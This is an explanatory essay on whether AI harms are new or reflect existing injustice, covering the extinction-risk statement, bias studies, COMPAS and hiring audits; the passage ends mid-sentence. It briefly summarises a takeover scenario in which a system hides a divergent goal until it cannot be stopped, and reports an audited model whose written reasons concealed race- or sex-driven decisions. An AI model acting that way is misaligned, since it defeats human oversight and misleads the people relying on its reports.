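# Are AI harms a new threat or a sign of existing injustice?

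## What are the two ways of framing AI harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people. Police have arrested the wrong person after a false match by facial recognition software, and workers have developed post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output. Many researchers, including the heads of companies that build the most capable systems, also warn that a future system could escape human control or help someone kill a great many people. Writers on AI disagree about how the present and feared harms are related. In the injustice framing, AI harms mainly reflect and expose inequalities that existed before the technology. In the catastrophic-risk framing, AI's most important danger is new, very large and possibly irreversible.

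### The "uncovering" argument

"The Real Danger of AI", a short essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams, presents the injustice framing. Its author is probably Beatrice Dias, an assistant professor at the University of Pittsburgh's School of Education and a Common Dreams contributor. Dias wrote a very similar essay for Flux in 2023, and the Common Dreams piece seems to date from the same year because it mentions a "current panic" after the arrival of ChatGPT.

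The essay starts from the word "apocalypse", which comes from a Greek word for revealing or uncovering. The author argues that technology mirrors what a society values, but a "veil of coding" hides the reflection. Perhaps, then, an AI apocalypse mainly threatens to reveal "deeply embedded coded injustices, prejudices, and fallacies", until nobody can ignore them. The essay's historical example is a humanoid automaton that Westinghouse built in 1930 in the likeness of a Black sharecropper, and that journalists called by a racist nickname. Its present-day example is the labour behind automation, much of it done by people whom the author describes as a "racialized, and gendered underclass".

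The etymology is a metaphor, not evidence that AI systems bring old prejudice to light. Testing that takes audits and experiments. The essay also argues both that advanced systems will reveal injustice and that they "further veil" existing disparities. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if someone with access to the records investigates. A vendor's claim that its software is objective hides a disparity until an auditor, a journalist or a lawyer compares the outcomes for different groups.

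### The warning of catastrophe

The best-known statement of the opposite view is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories. People outside the industry also signed, including the climate writer Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister.

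Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, which philosophers define as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued for acting early. He said that the public paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that governments should set up institutions before AI risks catch them off guard. He also called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built an atomic bomb. The reasoning is that safeguards take years to build and extinction allows no second attempt, so it would be too late to start once the harm is visible.

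The sentence leaves out how extinction would happen, and proponents often turn to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an explanation. Thelot (2026) summarises his argument in *The AI Apocalypse*. A system that reaches human-level ability could improve itself at an accelerating rate and soon surpass its makers. If its goal differs from theirs, even if that goal is as trivial as making paperclips, it could take up the world's resources and appear harmless until nobody can stop it. Each of these steps can be challenged, but proponents regard the danger as new because none of them requires a prejudiced designer or an unequal society.

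Thelot retells the argument in order to reject it. Thelot argues that the warnings follow the plot of religious end-times stories, from a corrupt world through prophecy and tribulation to salvation, and so matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. The warnings do resemble those stories, but the resemblance does little to settle whether the warnings are right. Thelot's own secular example of the plot is an approaching asteroid, and astronomers would have to check its orbit however familiar the story sounded.

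Proponents do not generally claim that present harms are unimportant. The same press release calls it "crucial" to address the damage that AI already does, and Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. The sentence that people signed includes none of this. According to its preamble, discussion of AI already covered a broad spectrum of risks, and the most severe ones were hard to raise. The brevity was therefore deliberate, and critics object to it.

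### One hiring system, seen twice

In *Framing*, the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined the term as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text need not do all four. In Entman's example, American reporters covering the cold war identified civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

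Wording alone can change a decision. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. Only 22 percent chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

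Suppose an employer buys software to score job applications, and the software rejects applicants from an ethnic minority far more often than others with the same qualifications. Writers in the two camps could agree on all these facts and still give different accounts of the case.

| | Injustice framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | People whom employers already shut out lose work again, and now have nobody to appeal to. | The software does something its makers did not intend, and they failed to notice before selling it. |
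| **Cause** | The software learned from years of biased hiring, and the employer wanted to save on recruiters. | Developers cannot yet specify a goal reliably or tell what a trained system has learned. |
| **Moral judgement** | The employer and the vendor wrong these applicants and profit from it. | The makers were careless. With a far more capable system, the same carelessness could be beyond repair. |
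| **Remedy** | Give applicants a right to challenge decisions, make the employer liable and reform its hiring, with or without the software. | Require tests before release, fund research on control and hold back more capable systems until they pass. |

Many people who worry about catastrophe would describe this case only as discrimination. Entman's concept of framing applies to a message as well as to the person behind it, and one person can use both frames. The right-hand column shows how the case looks when a writer treats it as a small instance of the larger danger.

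Most of the disagreement comes from the second row. If the employer scraps the software and hands the applications back to its old recruiters, the technical fault is gone, but the minority applicants may fare no better. If the employer instead reforms its hiring and the vendor retrains the software on fair decisions, these applicants get their interviews, but the vendor still cannot tell what its next, more powerful product will do. Each remedy leaves the other camp's problem unsolved, which is some reason to think that the two framings describe different causes rather than the same cause in rival ways.

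### Revelation, distraction and priority

Critics of catastrophe talk often make three claims together. The revelation claim is that AI systems expose existing prejudice and inequality. The distraction argument is that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention and resources from present harms, meaning the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful accusation, surveillance and exploited labour. Both are claims about fact, whereas the priority claim is a judgement that one class of harm should receive more attention and money than the other. Either camp can make a priority claim, but the one discussed here favours present harms.

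None of the three entails another, as some invented cases show.

- An audit of a bank's lending software exposes decades of refusals to one district. Newspapers report it in full, and no reporter or grant moves to the subject of extinction. Suppose also that catastrophe is likely enough to deserve the larger budget. Then the revelation claim is true, while the distraction argument and the priority claim are false.
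- A medical chatbot recommends wrong doses to rich and poor alike, through a fault that reflects no old prejudice. A warning about extinction drives the story off the front page, and a regulator moves its inspectors to the new subject. The distraction argument is true here and the revelation claim false. If the catastrophic danger is grave enough, the regulator was right to move them, and the priority claim is false too.
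- The same chatbot makes the same mistakes, but the warning has no effect on coverage or staffing. The catastrophe is very improbable and nobody knows how to make it less so, whereas a cheap correction would stop the wrong doses. Now the priority claim is true without the other two.

These claims need different evidence. Audits can help show whether AI harms reveal existing injustice, while records of where attention and money went over time can help show whether concern about one kind of harm distracts from another. The claim that one kind of harm should take priority also needs estimates of how likely and how preventable each harm is, and a view of how to weigh them.

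Keeping the claims apart also changes how the essays read. The passage about uncovering in the Common Dreams essay is a revelation claim. The narratives that the essay says "distract us" from exploitative practices are about the promise of technology, so it criticizes optimists as much as people who predict doom. In Flux, Dias does not ask for exclusive priority. She writes that society cannot afford to work on future threats "without also attending to" present ones. Hendrycks could almost agree with her on that point, although they would disagree about causes. Dias wants to dismantle an exploitative economic framework, while Hendrycks asks for international cooperation like that on nuclear arms.

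Entman's work also suggests how distraction could happen without anyone denying that discrimination exists. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he notes, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people came to support it and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. If AI policy became an argument over whether to pause development or adopt a lighter set of safety tests, a worker's right to contest an automated rejection could drop out of the debate in the same way. This is plausible, but whether it has happened with AI is an empirical question.

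### The dispute from 2016 to 2023

Each framing is associated with a research community. AI ethics focuses on fairness and accountability in deployed systems, while AI safety focuses on controlling more capable ones. The two communities are not sharply divided, and some people work in both.

The distraction argument was in print well before ChatGPT. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, published an essay in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Bostrom about machines smarter than people had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" was a distraction from sexism and racism in systems already in use. Crawford observed that the loudest voices belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might be an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while for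 people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". Her observation may explain why some fears get attention sooner than others, but it doesn't show whether the fear of superintelligence is justified.

Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, made a narrower case in *Nature* that October. They had helped organise four White House workshops on AI that year, and their complaint was more about researchers than the public. Hospitals and courtrooms were already using autonomous systems, yet Crawford and Calo found "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" on human populations. That gap would have been worth closing even if nobody had written about superintelligence. They proposed social-systems analysis, the study of how a system affects the people and institutions around it.

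Over the following years, several books developed the injustice framing. Safiya Noble, in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), wrote about racism and sexism in search results. Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), followed automated decisions in American welfare, homelessness and child-protection services. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation. Dias, writing in Flux, explains that the term covers technology that reinforces old inequities while appearing objective, innovative or benevolent. Much of this work concerns structural injustice, the disadvantage that institutions and ordinary practices produce whether or not anyone intends it. Dias gives the example of predictive policing, taken from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Police software marks places with many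 arrests as hot spots and sends officers there. But arrest figures reflect where the police have been looking as well as where crime occurs, so the software can repeat an old bias and present it as a finding.

The quarrel became public in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, released an open letter in late March. Its signatories, in the text published in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege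 that some of us don't have."

Mitchell and her co-authors, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, responded to the letter on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its emphasis on "powerful digital minds". They traced this emphasis to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also held that talk of digital minds misplaces accountability, which lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted companies to be transparent about training data and model designs, and accountable for their products'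 outputs.

This reply relies far more on the arguments about distraction and priority than on the argument that AI reveals existing injustice. Mass copying of artists' work and floods of synthetic media are not simply old prejudices coming to light, and the four researchers most often blame the profit motive of present-day companies. Part of the injustice camp therefore already accepts that AI adds harms of its own.

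The tone of the debate hardened after the Center for AI Safety published its statement two months later. Writing in Scientific American in August 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismissed rogue all-powerful machines as a "fantasy" resting on "junk science". They urged policymakers to study what happens when officials delegate authority to automated systems, including heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. In October, the essay *AI Risks* on Schneier on Security (2023) described a debate among factions that mostly promoted their own views without acknowledging alternatives.

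The camps have shifted since then. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams treated preventing the loss of control over advanced AI as a progressive cause, and praised Senator Bernie Sanders for seeking a treaty against it. The dispute flared up again in September 2026.

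## Do AI systems reveal prejudice that was already there?

The claim that AI systems reveal existing prejudice implies both that the disparities in a system's output come from inequality older than the system and that people find out about this inequality because of the system. Software can reproduce an old prejudice for years without anyone outside the company noticing, and in that case only the first is true.

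Inequality can enter a system by several routes. Developers may train it on text or records that contain prejudice. They may also have it predict something that depends on how institutions treated people in the past. Recorded outcomes can also differ between groups, for instance because police arrest members of one group more often. A system that uses such records correctly will still make one kind of mistake more often about one group. The classic studies of these routes date from 2016 to 2019. Later tests on language models have had mixed results, some of them in the opposite direction.

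### Prejudice in text

Before chatbots, much language software relied on word embeddings. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, often about 300, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Each list works like an arrow in space, and words used in similar contexts have arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

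Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings to look for prejudice in ordinary web text. They modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. People are much quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. Psychologists take this difference in speed as a sign that people associate the paired ideas.

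The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces speed with cosine. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for careers and for family life. The score of a single word w is its average similarity to the first set of attributes minus its average similarity to the second:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean cos(w, b) over all b in B

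The effect size d compares the scores of the two target sets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is a small example with invented cosines.

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

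The men's names average 0.15 and the women's −0.10, a gap of 0.25. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.1346, so d is about 1.86. The largest possible value is 2, so this is a very strong association. It could still be due to chance, because four names can form two labelled pairs in six ways, and the real grouping would have the largest gap one time in six by chance alone. The actual test therefore uses more words and checks how often a random regrouping of them produces a bigger gap than the real one.

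The figures that follow come from an earlier version, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). The researchers used word lists from published psychological studies to test GloVe, a ready-made embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in web text |
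|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names with career, women's names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |

Every association has the same direction in the text as in people. The figures for text are larger, but this doesn't mean that the web is more prejudiced than its users, because the text figures measure variation among words and the human figures measure variation among people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly.

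They also used the names from a field experiment on hiring. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the names, and found that candidates with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50. This is suggestive, though closeness to pleasant words is only a rough proxy for getting an interview.

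Other tests compared associations in the text with real-world statistics. For 50 occupations, the researchers measured how strongly each job title was associated with female words and compared this with the share of women in the job, using American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

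The preference for European American names in the text is a prejudice, but the link between "nurse" and female words is largely an accurate record of who works as a nurse. Past unfairness may account for a good deal of that pattern. The formula measures both associations in the same way as a dislike of insects, so it cannot separate them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues accept this. They define prejudice as bias with harmful consequences, and conclude that recognising it takes knowledge of a society rather than an algorithm. They also chose associations that psychologists had already documented, so their study added little to what psychologists knew about those prejudices. It did provide good evidence that text carries old prejudices into machines.

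Later researchers have been cautious about the method. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes openly held and unconscious bias. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a large effect could be an artefact of how word vectors are distributed in the space, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. These are good reasons to distrust the size of any single result, but they cast less doubt on the overall pattern, because the original researchers found similar effects in a second embedding, trained on news articles. The correlation with employment figures is also hard to explain as an artefact of the vectors' distribution.

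### Predicting cost instead of illness

A system can pick up inequality even from accurate records. American health systems buy software that identifies patients with complex needs, so that they can offer these patients extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such product, which affected millions of people. The study compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same risk score, using the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large academic hospital.

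At the score above which the software automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more signs of uncontrolled illness. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the patients who would get help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

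The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted the cost of care well for both Black and White patients. Its developers had trained it to predict cost on the plausible theory that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on them than on equally ill White patients. The software therefore rated patients with poor access to care as healthier than they were.

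The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In a national dataset, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. The repair was easy, which counts against one version of the injustice framing, in which only social reform can help. But while the new target sends more Black patients to the programme, it doesn't remove whatever kept them away from doctors in the first place.

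This is probably the clearest support for the first part of the revelation claim. The gap in spending existed before the software, the researchers traced the disparity to that gap, and correcting for it removed most of the disparity. But "prejudice" isn't quite the word for what they found, because the software could fail Black patients without any programmer or doctor disliking them. The injustice was structural, passed on through billing, budgeting and cost prediction.

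Findings from one hospital are a narrow basis for claims about a whole industry. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and his co-authors acknowledged their findings might not apply to other implementations. To catch such problems earlier, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that health data be checked before anyone builds a product on it. Their measure uses learning curves, which plot how performance improves as a system is trained on more examples.

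### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers also had medical records, so they could show that health costs were a poor substitute for illness. In criminal justice, researchers often have no better record to use. American courts use software to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, using data from Broward County in Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as White people to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

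Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both racial groups, because about the same share of people with that rating reoffended in each. Northpointe's figures were correct, and so were the ones it was responding to.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could be. Her argument needs four quantities:

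- the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends
- the false positive rate FPR, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates as high risk
- the false negative rate FNR, the share of reoffenders whom it rates as low risk
- the positive predictive value PPV, the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend

ProPublica compared the two error rates, while Northpointe compared the PPV. Simple counting connects them. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN(1 − FNR) of them as high risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

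FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both. In the first group, FPR = 1 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 30 percent. In the second it is 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 12.9 percent. The same result in head counts, for 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
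| Reoffend, and had a high-risk rating | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend, but had a high-risk rating | 150 | 90 |
| PPV | 350 of 500 = 70% | 210 of 300 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 12.9% |

If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve about two months longer on average than their counterparts in group B. This can happen without anyone programming the tool to be biased against group A. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally likely to be correct for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it makes no mistakes. The same is true of a judge who sorts people into high and low risk.

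In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for the 3,696 Black defendants and 39 percent for the 2,454 White defendants, so some imbalance in COMPAS's predictions was inevitable. A designer can choose whether it appears in the error rates or in the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants labelled high-risk who reoffend. If COMPAS had kept its PPV and matched the two groups' false positive rates, it would have missed around 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting the PPVs differ may sometimes be better, and that even small differences allow a lot of flexibility in balancing the error rates.

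Her identity treats p, the reoffending rate, as given. In practice, p comes from police and court records, which, like the arrest figures behind predictive policing, depend on whom the police catch. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. So some people recorded as law-abiding did reoffend, and if police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness study based on these records may mislead.

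Suppose that, in the example above, exactly half the people in each group reoffend, but police catch every reoffender in group A and only three in five in group B. The records then show 500 reoffenders in group A and 300 in group B, and every number in the table stays the same. The table would also be the same if police caught every reoffender in both groups and people in group B really did reoffend less. The formula uses only recorded outcomes, so it cannot show whether the difference between the groups comes from conduct or policing. To find out, researchers need evidence from outside the justice system, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed.

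People who see AI harms as a sign of existing injustice usually assume the first explanation, that uneven policing produced the numbers. That may well be right in many places, but COMPAS did not reveal it. ProPublica's analysis exposed a real difference in who is harmed by the tool's mistakes. Readers who took this as proof of prejudice in the software or the police concluded more than the data supported. So did Northpointe's defenders if they took an equal PPV to mean that the records were fair.

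### Dialect prejudice in language models

Since about 2020, developers have added training steps that discourage language models from producing openly offensive output. In one common method, human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. After such training, a simple test for prejudice may find very little.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for prejudice that this training might have missed. They borrowed a technique from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English, without mentioning race, and measured which words the models predicted in a sentence such as "a person who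 says this tends to be...". Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, including 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. They tested twelve models, from the early GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4.

The adjectives that the models associated most strongly with African American English were largely insults. Three of the top five for the older models, "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, most of the models produced more favourable descriptions than Americans had given in any survey in the series, the latest from 2012.

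Dialect also changed the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the prompt said the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. No court decides cases this way, but the trials isolate the effect of dialect because everything else is the same. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

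A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, bears most directly on the claim that AI reveals existing prejudice. When African Americans were mentioned by name, the average favourability of the models' stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the models were instead prompted with African American dialect, it stayed at around −1, with no significant change. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more of the hidden kind. The training had removed the prejudice that a user might notice and left the rest in place. The AI system had inherited an old prejudice, but part of it stayed hidden until researchers designed a test to find it.

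The paper also reports that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists have recorded in people. That comparison is weaker because people in the surveys were asked to describe an ethnic group by name, while the models judged the writers of particular texts. Showing whether the models were harsher than the society that produced their training text would require knowing how people in 2024 would have judged the same tweets.

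### Hiring audits that point the other way

If language models simply reflect old prejudice, they should favor White applicants over Black ones and, for many jobs, men over women. Employers in the résumé experiment favored White-sounding names, and so did the 2016 embedding. Recent audits of language models' hiring decisions mostly don't find this pattern.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked models to screen candidates for interviews, varying only the signs of each candidate's race and sex. The models included one from Anthropic, where Marks works; products from OpenAI and Google that were current in mid-2025; and several that anyone can download. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, this worked, and the gap between groups was close to zero.

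Then the researchers made the task more like real recruitment. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percent appeared between the groups' interview rates. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 percent to 11 percent. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. When a model had to reason in writing before it answered, the gap sometimes disappeared, but it came back when the researchers added the 10 percent limit.

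Meta, one of the companies, says on its careers page that it wants "people from all backgrounds", and Karvonen and Marks tested whether the models took such phrases as a request for diversity. The gap stayed about the same size after they deleted all of them. Another possible explanation is that training against discrimination may overcorrect. The change from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 shows that such training can alter how a model treats a group that the user names. But Karvonen and Marks did not establish a cause, and because every prompt contained a warning against bias, their study does not show how the models would behave without one.

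The hiring study's findings seem to contradict those on dialect, but a model can have different associations with different cues. A college is a sign of education and achievement, whereas people often treat dialect as a sign of the lack of them. This explanation seems more likely than one in which models favour Black people when race is explicit and disfavour them when it is only implied. In one hiring experiment, the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni group. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory are mainly White ones of broadly similar standing. The models favoured graduates of the Black colleges, although the prompt never mentioned race.

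Other audits have found biases that differ in size and direction. Karvonen and Marks report that JobFair, a 2024 benchmark, found bias against men. They also describe a large 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues, which included job descriptions and locations and found race and gender gaps of only 1 to 2 percent. In that study, women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower. Karvonen and Marks used hiring prompts without detailed job descriptions and tested only Black and White, male and female candidates, so their 12 percent figure is not a measure of what happens in actual recruitment.

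A model's behaviour depends on its training text, later corrections by its developers and the details of the prompt, and the training text often contains old prejudice. A model that favours Black candidates may still be mirroring society, since society also contains efforts to correct discrimination. But if a preference for either group counts as mirroring society, no audit could be evidence against the claim that models mirror society, and the claim no longer predicts anything.

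The hiring results don't show that the software is neutral, either. A White man who loses an interview because of a sentence about company culture has also suffered discrimination. But it is hard to say that this discrimination reveals an existing injustice, because earlier studies documented injustice in the opposite direction.

### Algorithms as evidence of discrimination

Software that discriminates may leave better evidence of it than a person would. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) makes the best-known case for this. Mullainathan also worked on the résumé experiment and the hospital study.

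They start from the difficulty of proving discrimination by people. They think the main problem is attribution, or working out which part of a process produced a gap. Suppose a firm interviews few women. The reason might be prejudice, a difference in the applicants' experience, or a requirement that sounds neutral but happens to exclude women. A manager who discriminated can lie about it, and many would not know their own reasons well enough to tell the truth.

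The source of a gap between groups is easier to find in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's. The algorithm's builders had to choose an outcome to predict, a set of possible predictors and a sample of past cases to learn from. If they kept a record of these choices, an investigator can change one, rerun the process and see whether the gap closes. The investigator can also submit the same application twice under different names, which can't be done with a recruiter who remembers the first one.

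The hospital study was an investigation of this kind. Researchers replaced one target with another and measured how much of the disparity went away. No one could have rerun the decisions of several hundred doctors in the same way. Karvonen and Marks did something similar with individual résumés and found 63 that one model accepted or rejected depending only on the candidate's apparent race or sex, which is about as direct as evidence of discrimination can be.

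The researchers found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning the model wrote out for the same 63 cases. The model gave neutral-sounding justifications for decisions that a change of name would have reversed. An employer who read only these explanations would have concluded that nothing was wrong. In this respect a language model is no more transparent than the evasive manager, but researchers can repeat its decision with a different name.

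Karvonen and Marks could also examine and alter the inner workings of models that anyone can download. They recorded the numbers inside a model as it processed examples involving Black and White people, or men and women, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. The result is a direction along which the model represents race or sex. They then shifted every new case to the midpoint between the two groups on that direction, so that the model could no longer use it to tell them apart. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percent, including in the test with colleges. This makes it more likely that the models had been responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige. An employer who runs such a model could apply the same correction.

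Kleinberg and his co-authors call it naive, and even dangerous, to treat "algorithmic" as a synonym for "objective". Results are very sensitive to the choices of the people who build a system, so regulating algorithms means regulating those people. Writers in the injustice camp would agree with nearly all of this, but they are mostly less optimistic that anyone will be in a position to check those choices.

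The main objection to the second part of the revelation claim is that a system reveals nothing unless someone outside can get its data and test it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote in 2016 that AI could make prejudice explicit and open to correction, "at least where the algorithms and outcomes are open to inspection". Without inspection they expected the opposite, since a company may run a flawed procedure for years without anyone re-examining it.

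The famous cases all depended on unusual access. ProPublica could get the COMPAS scores through a public records request because a sheriff's office held them. Obermeyer and his co-authors had both a hospital's scores and its medical records. The hiring audit could test commercial models because their makers sell access to the public, but its internal correction was possible only on models that anyone can download. Hofmann and colleagues had to change their method for some tests of GPT-4 because OpenAI did not show outsiders all the probabilities the method required.

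Testing a model also doesn't reveal how it is used in practice. Anyone can pay to send invented résumés to a chatbot, but that won't show how an actual employer has set it up, which applicants it rejected or whether a manager overruled it. Employers and vendors hold these records and have little reason to volunteer them unless the law requires it.

The public also cannot rely on companies to find such problems in their own checks. The hospital software predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients, so a vendor that tested only those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

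## What harm does the technology itself add?

If AI systems only passed on old injustice, replacing a human decision-maker with software would leave the people affected about as badly off as before. To test this, researchers have to compare outcomes under the system with outcomes under the human process it replaced. The difference is the harm the technology adds, which is negative if the system reduces harm. Researchers can't calculate it from the system's results alone. ProPublica, for example, counted how often COMPAS wrongly rated Black and White defendants as high risk, but not how often judges made the same mistake without it.

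It is often difficult to compare these systems with human decision-makers. Employers seldom record why their recruiters turned people down, and some systems do things that no official did before, such as scoring every benefit claimant in a country. Bail is one of the few areas where researchers have had good, large-scale records of human decisions.

### Bail decisions with and without a model

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law tells them to base this on what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with a model, using the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law allows judges to consider. It used facts such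 as the current charge and criminal record, but not race.

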